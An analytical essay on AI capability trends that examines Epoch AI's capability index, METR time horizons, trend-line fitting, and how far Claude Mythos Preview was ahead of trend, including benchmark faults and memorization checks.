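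Epoch AI guarded against overfitting with two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters. Both favored the bent line over a single straight one, by factors of about 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line won 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is decent evidence that the pace changed but poor evidence of when, because the 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The slope ratio is also uncertain, at 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI did not test the bent line against a smooth curve, which would have no breakpoint.

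The rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models come from Epoch AI's September 2026 update. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

One analysis has a bend in April and the other has a new line in September, mostly because the lines have to meet in the first analysis but not in the second. On September 12, 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. Joined lines can't jump 4.7 points in a day, so the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the higher level by then. If we extend the two September lines backward, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model existed. A joined fit can therefore put a bend in early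 2024 even if nothing happened then.

Progress may have sped up in the spring of 2024, before o1-mini. The record among models without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, up to GPT-4.5, or about 11 a year. The quoted 6 points a year averages these two periods. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-4's head start explains part of the slow first period. The record fits a spring speedup that reasoning models then carried further about as well as it fits a single step in September, and the scores are too noisy to tell which happened.

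The two analyses also give different estimates of the old pace, 8.3 and 6 points a year, because the first includes the steep climb of 2022 and the second starts at GPT-4.

In METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a bend at a third date, October 2024, with a speedup of 40%. The time scale may have made the bend look smaller. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

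In METR's older estimates, the best horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, almost entirely inside the flat region. It then rose to nearly 5 hours in thirteen months. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, progress before October 2024 was slower than METR's plot suggests, and the change afterwards was larger. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

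METR found more recently that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. According to Zvi, the baseline for that comparison is March 2024 to October 2025, when the pace was already faster after the 2024 bend, so this doubling would come on top of the one in 2024.

### Curves that agree about the past

A curve and a straight line can be almost impossible to tell apart in the data and still diverge quickly afterwards. Suppose that two years of scores follow a quadratic, and that the best straight line stays within 1 point of it. The difference would not be visible, since the intervals around single ECI scores are often 5 points wide. But the quadratic is 3.5 points above the line six months after the data end, 7 points above it after a year, and 17 after two years. At the six-month range of Epoch AI's main test, the gap is still within the noise, which helps explain why several curves did well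 there.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same thing with real data. It fits four curves to METR's results, and they match the past about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates at which each curve reaches horizons of one month and 125 years of human work. The 125-year level is associated with one well-known forecast of fully automated programming.

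| Curve for ability over time | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher objected that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of these four curves. A refit with all the available models left the four about as close as before. The essay also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the data left that date where the starting assumptions had put it.

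*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the straight line. It fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and finds that growth began to slow in June 2025. A second version multiplies one S-curve for the underlying model by another for reasoning. Its forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

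Their simple S-curve fit the past scores much more closely than METR's line did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted in minutes and METR fitted in logarithms, and the error was measured in minutes. They also tested all the curves on the same data used to fit them, and their two-part model has more adjustable parameters. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible and did not claim to have proved one.

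Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple version. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the point where growth starts to slow. If growth started to slow in June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes, the ceiling would be a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, was 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was 5 hours. The two-part version fit the data for longer, but METR still found exponential growth on some kinds of task in November 2026.

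METR distrusts S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so until growth slows, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, early data can't rule out a ceiling. Forecasters therefore have to choose the shape of the curve using something other than the scores, such as an argument about how long companies can keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

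That choice can change a forecast by many years. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) described a forecast by the AI Futures group that assumes each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the one before. One number sets how much faster, and there is little data to estimate it. Changing that number can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050.

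### What an uncertainty band leaves out

Most charts shade a band around the trend line. The band covers only the errors that the analyst simulated, which differ from one analyst to another, but readers tend to take it as the range of what could happen.

In its original paper, METR estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range from 166 to 240. It got the range by resampling its task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and refitting the line each time, so the range reflects chance in the choice of tasks. Much of that chance affects all models together, because an easier set of tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the line up but barely changes its slope. METR therefore trusts the slope more than any single horizon.

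An error that affects only the longest tasks changes the slope of the trend line. METR acknowledged in its January post that if its estimates of human time for the long tasks are systematically off, the apparent speedup of 2025 is off too. The March 2026 correction had a similar effect, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less (METR, 2026). At one doubling every 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

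*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend line. It resamples the models, whereas METR resampled the tasks, so its uncertainty band reflects the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. The date ranges in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* are also too narrow, because the essay treats the human completion times as exact.

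Epoch AI's band for the ECI is more complete. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 redrawn versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around the line to get a 90% range for the next record-setter. For January 1, 2027, that range runs from 166.2 to 176.4, a width equal to more than eight months of progress.

Each of these bands assumes that its curve has the right shape. With 95% probability, the straight line in the table above reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and the quadratic does so between July 2028 and March 2032. Someone who does not know which of the two curves is right therefore faces a range of more than five years, from July 2028 to October 2033, without considering the S-curve.

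A band also assumes that the future will resemble the period used to fit the line. In mid-September 2024, the band around Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning ran from 127.4 to 137.8. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was inside the band. By mid-December the top of the band had risen to 139.2, and o1 scored above it at 142.7, even though Epoch AI drew the band using models released up to February 2025, some of which no forecaster could have used at the time.

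## How far ahead of the trend Claude Mythos Preview was

Estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's lead in general capability range from zero to seven months. The estimates use many of the same test scores, and they differ mostly because they compare the model with different earlier ones.

### Turning points into months

To find how many months a model is ahead of trend, divide its distance above the trend line by the line's monthly rise:

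months ahead = (model's score − line on the release date) ÷ (points per year ÷ 12)

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. It stood at 159.5 on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A hypothetical model that scored 163 that day would be 3.5 points above the line and about three months ahead of it, because the line reaches 163 in the first week of July.

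The faster the best models improve, the less time a given lead in points represents. If they were still gaining only 6 points a year, as they did before reasoning models, the same 3.5 points would be a lead of seven months.

A mistake in the unit of the scale doesn't change the estimate of how far ahead in time a model is, because it multiplies the distance from the trend and the slope by the same factor. Anthropic made such a mistake in its first AECI chart. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic gave the anchor value of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI gives it to the June version. Anthropic corrected this nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The mistake did not affect Mythos Preview's lead over earlier Claude models, but it can mislead anyone who reads AECI scores as public ECI scores. Todd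 heard that one conversion of AECI to ECI, which put Mythos Preview at about 161, was probably slightly too high for this reason.

Before the current dispute, the research group AI Impacts was already measuring jumps in years of earlier progress, to find sudden leaps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800 because of an invention. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only 5 years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The group counted leads of at least 10 years and found one or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so the share among all technology trends is probably lower.

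Those cutoffs don't work for AI models, because ten years of progress at the ECI's current pace would be 140 points, and GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years apart, differ by only 36. But the historical cases show how much a lead depends on the past trend. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing along a straight line or an exponential. Ship sizes had in fact followed something closer to a hyperbola, which reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years. Grace also had no full record of the world's largest ships and used British warships as a stand-in. Anyone measuring Mythos Preview's lead also has to choose a shape for the past trend and a group of models to represent it.

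### One model, several answers

*How good is Mythos?* estimates from Anthropic's chart, which includes only Anthropic's own models, that Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's numbers in the Opus 4.7 system card support the low end of that range. A line through the company's earlier record-setting models rises 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, or 5.1 months ahead.

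To compare the model with those of other companies, the essay had to estimate its score on the public index, ECI, and did so in three ways. The first ran Anthropic's published results through Epoch AI's public code, using only the tests that Epoch AI also uses. This gave 160.35, or about one month ahead of the trend. The second replaced one programming test, SWE-bench Verified, with a better one, SWE-bench Pro, and added a few tests that Epoch AI leaves out. This gave 161.5, or two months ahead. The third converted the model's AECI score to ECI, based on models that have both scores, and gave 161.

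| Method | Compared with | Public ECI score | Months ahead | Range in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's chart | Earlier Claude models | none | 5 to 7 | none given |
| Published scores in Epoch AI's code | All companies' models | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with other benchmarks | All companies' models | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| AECI converted to ECI | All companies' models | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

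The essay used a trend line fitted only to models older than Mythos Preview. Measured against Epoch AI's September line, which includes later record-setting models, the leads are about a week shorter.

Another index gives a similar result. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, calculates an ability score from the results that companies report for their own models. Mythos Preview scored 186.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 177.0. The best score had risen by about 3 points a month since the release of o1, so the 9.6-point gain equaled a little over three months of progress. It came in two months, which put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the trend. The reported results may be too high, though, since Donahue cites earlier research in which companies overstated their models' scores by about 1.1 percentage points on average.

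People also state the lead in two ways that are easy to confuse. Todd says that on Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. That is a lead of about four months, since two months of progress were expected on trend.

### Claude against Claude, or against everyone

The writer Ramez Naam put Anthropic's scores on the public scale and plotted them with other companies' models. Zvi wrote in April that Mythos Preview broke from the trend of earlier Claude models but not from the industry trend. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, while Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead.

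The public table, updated long after Naam's chart, supports this. The table below compares each of Anthropic's largest models with Epoch AI's line on the day the model came out, using the lower public estimate for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | ECI | Line that day | Distance in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.02 | 147.08 | 3.5 behind |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.44 | 149.99 | 4.8 behind |
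| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.97 | 154.30 | 3.7 behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 154.98 | 157.14 | 1.9 behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 160.35 (estimate) | 159.51 | 0.7 ahead |

The same table also shows Mythos Preview's lead on the public index if only Claude models count. Between February 2025 and February 2026, six Claude models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, each set a new Claude record. A straight line through their scores rises 13.7 points a year and reaches 155.3 on April 7. An estimated score of 160.35 for Mythos Preview is 5 points above that, or 4.4 months ahead, and a score of 161.5 would be 5.4 months ahead. Both leads are close to the one on Anthropic's index.

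So most of the gap between "one or two months" and "five to seven months" comes from the comparison group. Todd suspects instead that the two indexes differ in content, with more programming and multi-step work in Anthropic's and more difficult mathematics in Epoch AI's. That may be true, but it can't explain much of the gap, because Naam's chart uses Anthropic's own scores, converted, and still puts the model close to the industry line, as a reader of Todd's essay pointed out.

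Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed that Naam's comparison was meaningful. Zvi thinks it is meaningful but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. He argues that those models did badly on the index because of particular weaknesses, which Mythos Preview probably shares. If it still scores level with its best rivals, he reasons, something has changed, and forecasts for later Claude models should change too. He maintained this view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

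The uneven results that Ho and colleagues found for Claude models give the premise some support. But a fixed weakness would keep Claude roughly the same distance below the trend line, and that distance had already shrunk from 4.8 months to 1.9 between August 2025 and February 2026. On Donahue's scale, Opus 4.6 was the top model in February, 3 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. At least part of the apparent break in April is the end of a catch-up that had been under way for half a year.

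The industry line is better for judging whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, because a company that draws level with its rivals does not move the frontier. Zvi's comparison is better for guessing how good Anthropic's next model will be, although a company can only catch up once. Readers in the spring often saw one of the two answers without being told which question it addressed. When METR's chart caused alarm in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, cited Naam's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and noted that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. That is a fair description of the industry comparison, but it is not evidence against Zvi's.

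### Dating a model that nobody could buy

If the model was released after the date on the chart, each month of difference takes a month off its lead over the trend, whatever its score. When the whole lead is a month or two, the date matters as much as any test result.

*How good is Mythos?* acknowledges that using the announcement date only for Mythos Preview is not a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale on April 16 and conceded that it fell short of Mythos Preview, which was still unreleased (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Epoch AI's trend line reaches a score of 160.35 at the end of April, so a model with that score that went on general sale in early June would have been more than a month behind the trend.

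OpenAI's o3 shows how much a model's measured lead can depend on which date is used. OpenAI announced o3 with striking test results in December 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. Dated by its release, o3 was 1.2 months ahead of the trend line, but dated by its announcement it would have been about five months ahead, assuming that the version OpenAI showed in December was as good as the one it released. If o3 is dated by the same rule as Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview's lead over the industry is not unusual.

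The early date can still be defended, because Mythos Preview existed and was doing useful work in April, and the trend line is supposed to track what developers can build. Todd compromised by adding a month for a full release, which changes the estimate from six months of progress in two months to six months in three. A stricter method would date every model from the day its developer first used it, but companies rarely publish that date. Zvi adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models, so some of the apparent lead may come from the extra time.

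The public release doesn't give a clear date either. In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and computer security, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without those safeguards. Neither was Mythos Preview, though Fable 5 is the closest publicly released equivalent in general capability.

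### Which tests count

The essay's second estimate is a month higher than its first because it uses different tests, and Mythos Preview's lead varied by test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the essay puts it 1.2 months ahead of trend without web search and 1.6 months ahead with tools. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it was on trend. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, it did not beat the existing record. Its two big leads were in programming, at about three months on SWE-bench Pro and ten months on SWE-bench Verified.

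Both benchmarks give a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and run the project's tests on the model's code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that it still counts toward the index. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

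At least 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty, which leaves at most 418 sound ones, or 83.6%. The best models had been stuck just below that level, at around 81%, since November 2025, so it looked like a ceiling. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed more than 50 faulty ones. Its ten-month lead on this test comes largely from the long plateau, because a nearly flat trend line takes a long time to reach any higher score.

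That is a good reason to leave out SWE-bench Verified, and the argument for including SWE-bench Pro is that different people designed it to avoid these faults. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on it, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But someone who adds tests after seeing the results will find it hard not to favor one side. The essay's author also points out a technical flaw in the second estimate, which is that the other models' ECI scores still come from the original set of tests.

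Gaps in the published scores may also make Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was. Anthropic did not report results on FrontierMath, which counts toward the public index. It did report the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%, which left little room to show a difference. If Todd is right that difficult mathematics drives the public index at its upper end, and Claude models are weaker there, an estimate without FrontierMath is too high. Nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could run the model to check.

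Faulty tests can also lower a model's score. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. According to Zvi, its score rose to 92.1% on version 2.1, in which the designers had removed some obstacles that blocked solutions.

### Had the model seen the answers?

Both programming tests take their problems and solutions from public code. A model trained on a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve similar problems. The sharp rise on SWE-bench Verified, past the score that sound problems alone allow, is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it. A very strong programmer could sometimes guess what the original developers had done, and OpenAI accepted that some models might arrive at the right function name on their own.

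Anthropic had another AI model judge how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorized each solution, and concluded that memorization was not a primary explanation for the gains on these tests. *How good is Mythos?* finds two problems with this analysis. First, the judge's median probability of memorization was higher on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on SWE-bench Verified (35%), although the designers of SWE-bench Pro chose code that developers are less likely to train on. Either Mythos Preview's training data contained more of those solutions than expected, or the judge's estimates are unreliable. Second, the chart in that part of the system card implies a score of 84.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the main table gives 77.8%.

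The other problem is that the check can mistake memorization for real improvement. The essay cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which all of a model's gains came from memorization and the detector was sometimes wrong. Anthropic's method consistently classified the gains as real. If the detector misses many memorized solutions, they stay among the problems marked as clean and keep the score on those problems high. The essay suggests checking more directly by showing the model only the opening sentence of a problem and asking it to state the rest.

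OpenAI's audit in February found that leaked solutions were much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and that no model could recite a complete Pro solution. Mythos Preview also did well on work it could not have memorized. Anthropic reported that outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It did not complete the task, partly for lack of time, even though the task had a clear signal of success. The result can't be converted into a number of months ahead of trend, but it makes it unlikely that the programming gains came entirely from memorization.

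SWE-bench Pro has little effect on the estimate of general capability. Removing it lowers the essay's higher estimate by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. By comparison, whether the model is compared with the industry's past progress or Claude's own makes a difference of about four months to the lead.

### How wide the uncertainty is

The ranges in the first table account for chance in the scores and in the fit of the line, but not for the choice of date or tests. Even without that added uncertainty, two of the three ranges for the industry comparison include zero. Mythos Preview was most likely one or two months ahead of the trend for the industry's best models when it was announced. The evidence fits a model exactly on trend almost as well, but it does not fit a six-month lead over the industry.

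Record-setting models also fall above and below the trend line, so a lead of this size is not unusual. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setter in the second week of April ran from 156.7 to 164.2, or from 2.5 months behind the line to 3.9 months ahead. All three public estimates are well inside that range. OpenAI's o1 was 1.4 months ahead when it came out, a slightly larger lead than o3's.

There is much stronger evidence for a lead over Anthropic's own earlier models. The lead is between four and seven months on two indexes built from different mixes of tests. Its size depends on a handful of earlier models, and Anthropic's error bars around the Mythos Preview score are large, but no reasonable choice of tests seems to remove it. One model isn't enough to tell whether the lead marked a lasting change of pace.

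METR's time horizon could not be used to check how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was, because METR's measurements became unreliable at about 16 hours, and the longest task in its collection at the time took people only 30 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the AECI to forecast a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, while Donahue used company-reported scores to forecast about 16 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 should have grown to between 16 and 17 hours by the day Mythos Preview was announced. Donahue's forecast therefore puts Mythos Preview on trend, and the other puts it more than five months ahead.

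### The model that disappointed people

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview, set off the opposite argument. Many people had expected the new version number to bring a leap, and when the model felt like a modest improvement, some took it as a sign that AI progress was running out.

GPT-5 was on trend. Its score is 150 by definition, but the other models determine where the trend line passes. On GPT-5's release date the line was at 150.07, so GPT-5 was two days behind the trend.

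GPT-5 and Mythos Preview are closer on this measure than their reputations suggest, but users had reason to feel a difference, because most people judge a new model against the last one they used, often from the same company. GPT-5 came 58 days after OpenAI's o3-pro, which had been almost exactly on the trend line, and gained 2.5 points over it. Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, which had been about two months behind the line, and gained more than 5 points even on the lower estimate. GPT-5 scored nearly 24 points higher than GPT-4, its predecessor by number, but OpenAI had already released most of that gain in o1 and o3.

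## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration

In April 2026, there were no later models to show whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. Anthropic still estimated the new rate of progress, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, worked out what the estimates would imply if that rate lasted.

### Two slopes and their ratio

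Anthropic applied a two-piece fit to its own index, the AECI. In such a fit, the analyst picks a breakpoint and compares the slopes on either side of it:

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint ÷ points per year before it

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. A ratio of 2 means models now gain in one year what used to take two. Anthropic tried placing the breakpoint at the releases of two different Claude models and got very different results.

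| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks barely changes the earlier slope, which is fitted to a long record, but more than doubles the later one. The two ratios come from the analyst's two choices of breakpoint, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval, and the true value may lie outside the range between them.

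Forecasts depend heavily on how a new model's progress is measured. Forecasting AI Futures multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by 4.28 and got about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. With time horizons doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would take Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 87. The same essay also estimated a gain of about 8 points from the scores on Anthropic's chart, or roughly six months of progress. That would be two doublings and a horizon of 48 hours.

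The two readings don't match, because a slope of 67.4 points a year would produce a gain of about 11 points in two months. The difference may arise because a fitted line need not pass through Opus 4.6's score, or because the reading by eye is off. The essay describes its numbers as extremely uncertain and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier.

### Why two models make a poor line

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope explains why that is a problem:

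standard error of the slope = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical error of one score, t is a model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. The sum under the root grows with the number of models, and grows faster with the length of the period they cover. The table assumes σ is 1.5 points, which is about right for recent frontier models on the public index.

| Models in the late segment | Time covered | Standard error, points a year | The same as a slope ratio, if the old pace is 15 |
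| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 2 months | 12.7 | 0.85 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 4.4 months | 5.8 | 0.38 |
| Seven models, one every two months | 12 months | 1.7 | 0.11 |

Errors of this size could not by themselves turn 15 points a year into 67. Most of the rest comes from dividing a gain by a short time. A one-time gain of 6 points adds 36 points a year to the slope if the models are two months apart, but only 6 points a year if they are twelve months apart. Any real gain over two months therefore looks like a very high annual rate, whether or not that rate lasts.

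The choice of date has a similar effect. The 8-point gain since Opus 4.6's release on February 5 gives a slope of 48 points a year if we date the new model from its announcement, 24 if we date it from the June release of Fable 5, and 154 if we date it from its first internal use on February 24. The last figure is unfair because it compares one model's internal debut with another's public release, but it shows how unreliable a slope based on two models can be.

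There is also a selection effect. When a model surprises people, they ask whether the trend has bent, and putting the breakpoint just before that model gives the steepest possible line. Anthropic reduced this problem by also reporting the fit with the earlier breakpoint, and the 1.86 from that fit has held up much better than the 4.28.

### How long one has to wait

Suppose models have been gaining 15 points a year. In one scenario, a model jumps 6 points and progress then continues at 15 points a year. In the other, the pace doubles to 30 points a year without a jump. The table shows the total gain since the change in each scenario.

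| Months since the change | Jump of 6, then 15 a year | Steady 30 a year | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 7.5 | −2.25 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 17.25 | 22.5 | 5.25 |
| 12 | 21 | 30 | 9 |

A one-off jump is ahead at first, but a lasting acceleration catches up after 4.8 months, when both have produced 12 points. A model released around then fits either explanation. At six months the acceleration leads by 1.5 points, which is no more than the typical error of a single score. At twelve months it leads by 9 points, which a careful observer should be able to see.

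We can work out the wait for other cases. If g is the gap we need before we trust the answer, then

months to wait = 12 × (size of jump + g) ÷ (new pace − old pace)

In April, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model was about 7.5 points wide. If the forecasts for a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration are that far apart, their ranges no longer overlap, so 7.5 is a reasonable value for g when there is only one new model.

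| New pace, with an old pace of 15 | Slope ratio | Lines cross after | Gap reaches 7.5 points after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22.5 | 1.5 | 9.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 30 | 2 | 4.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 45 | 3 | 2.4 months | 5.4 months |

A dramatic acceleration would therefore be clear within half a year, but a modest one could take nearly two years to distinguish from a one-off jump. Having several new models shortens the wait. Four models with independent errors would halve the scatter and bring the middle case down from 10.8 months to about eight, but in practice the errors are not independent, because all the models are measured with the same tests.

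During the wait, the slope ratio can also give a false alarm. If one new model comes out each month for a year, and the old pace of 15 points a year continues except for a single 6-point step halfway through, a straight line fitted to those twelve models rises about 24 points a year. The step tilts the line upward, and the slope ratio is about 1.6. Over two years, the same step would give a ratio of only 1.3. A ratio of about 1.5 measured over one year is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, at least if there was a jump in the middle of that year. Mythos Preview came out almost exactly halfway through the year that METR later measured, from October 2025 to October 2026.

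### What the released models did

Models released after Mythos Preview can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration. The table compares some of them with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, using scores from September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | Line that day | Distance in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.93 | 159.86 | 3.3 behind |
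| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.71 | 160.13 | 1.3 ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.73 | 161.49 | 3.2 behind |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.48 | 161.95 | 0.4 ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.06 | 163.12 | 1.7 behind |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.59 | 163.70 | 1.8 behind |

These scores show no sign of an industry-wide acceleration that began in April. If the pace had tripled, as Forecasting AI Futures supposed for the sake of argument, the best score should have risen by about 14 points between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of Opus 5. It rose one or two points above the public estimates for Mythos Preview. The newest models in Epoch AI's full data came out in mid-August, and none of them set a record. The scores don't include Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, or Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9.

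A milder acceleration that began earlier is harder to rule out. A line through the record-setters before GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, rises 12.7 points a year, and a line through those after it rises 18.3, about 1.45 times as fast. But the later line stops at Fable 5, so it leaves out the summer without a new record. Dividing the whole gain from GPT-5 Pro to September 1 by the elapsed time gives 13.5 points a year, hardly faster than before. That figure is probably too low, since the period starts on the day of a record and ends during a stretch without one.

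How much Claude models have sped up depends on whether we count Fable 5, which belongs to a new tier. From Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year on the public index. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, they gained 23.2 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Within the Opus tier, the pace from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 was 17.5 points a year, 1.3 times the earlier pace, and from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 it was only 14.3. Each of these slopes rests on two scores and could easily be off by several points a year, but none of the Opus figures is close to double the earlier pace.

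A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that a company gets a one-time gain when it starts selling a larger size of model, and that later models then improve at the old rate from the higher level. The commenter pointed to Opus 4.7, which continued the old trend on Anthropic's own index. Forecasting AI Futures agreed about Opus 4.7 but doubted that it was much of a test, because Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, leaving little time for the stronger model to help build it.

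The commenter also suggested that if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on output from Mythos, the larger model might only have kept the old trend going, and Opus 5 might stall for lack of good training data. Instead, Opus 5 scored 3.9 points above Opus 4.8 after eight weeks, which is faster than the old pace, though two scores that close in time are weak evidence of a trend.

### What the unreleased models add

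Anthropic kept updating its estimate in the documents that accompany its models. The ratios below may not all use the same breakpoint, so their order alone doesn't establish a trend.

| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appears | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
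| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| November | METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 |

The estimate fell from 4.28 as more models came out, and the later estimates are all near the 1.86 that Anthropic got in April with the longer late segment.

The figure for November comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal records, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. Its ratio of 1.9 covers progress since October 2025 and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the old pace was 15.5 AECI points a year, as in Anthropic's April fit, the new pace is about 29, with an interval from 23 to 43.

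METR also judged, more loosely, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

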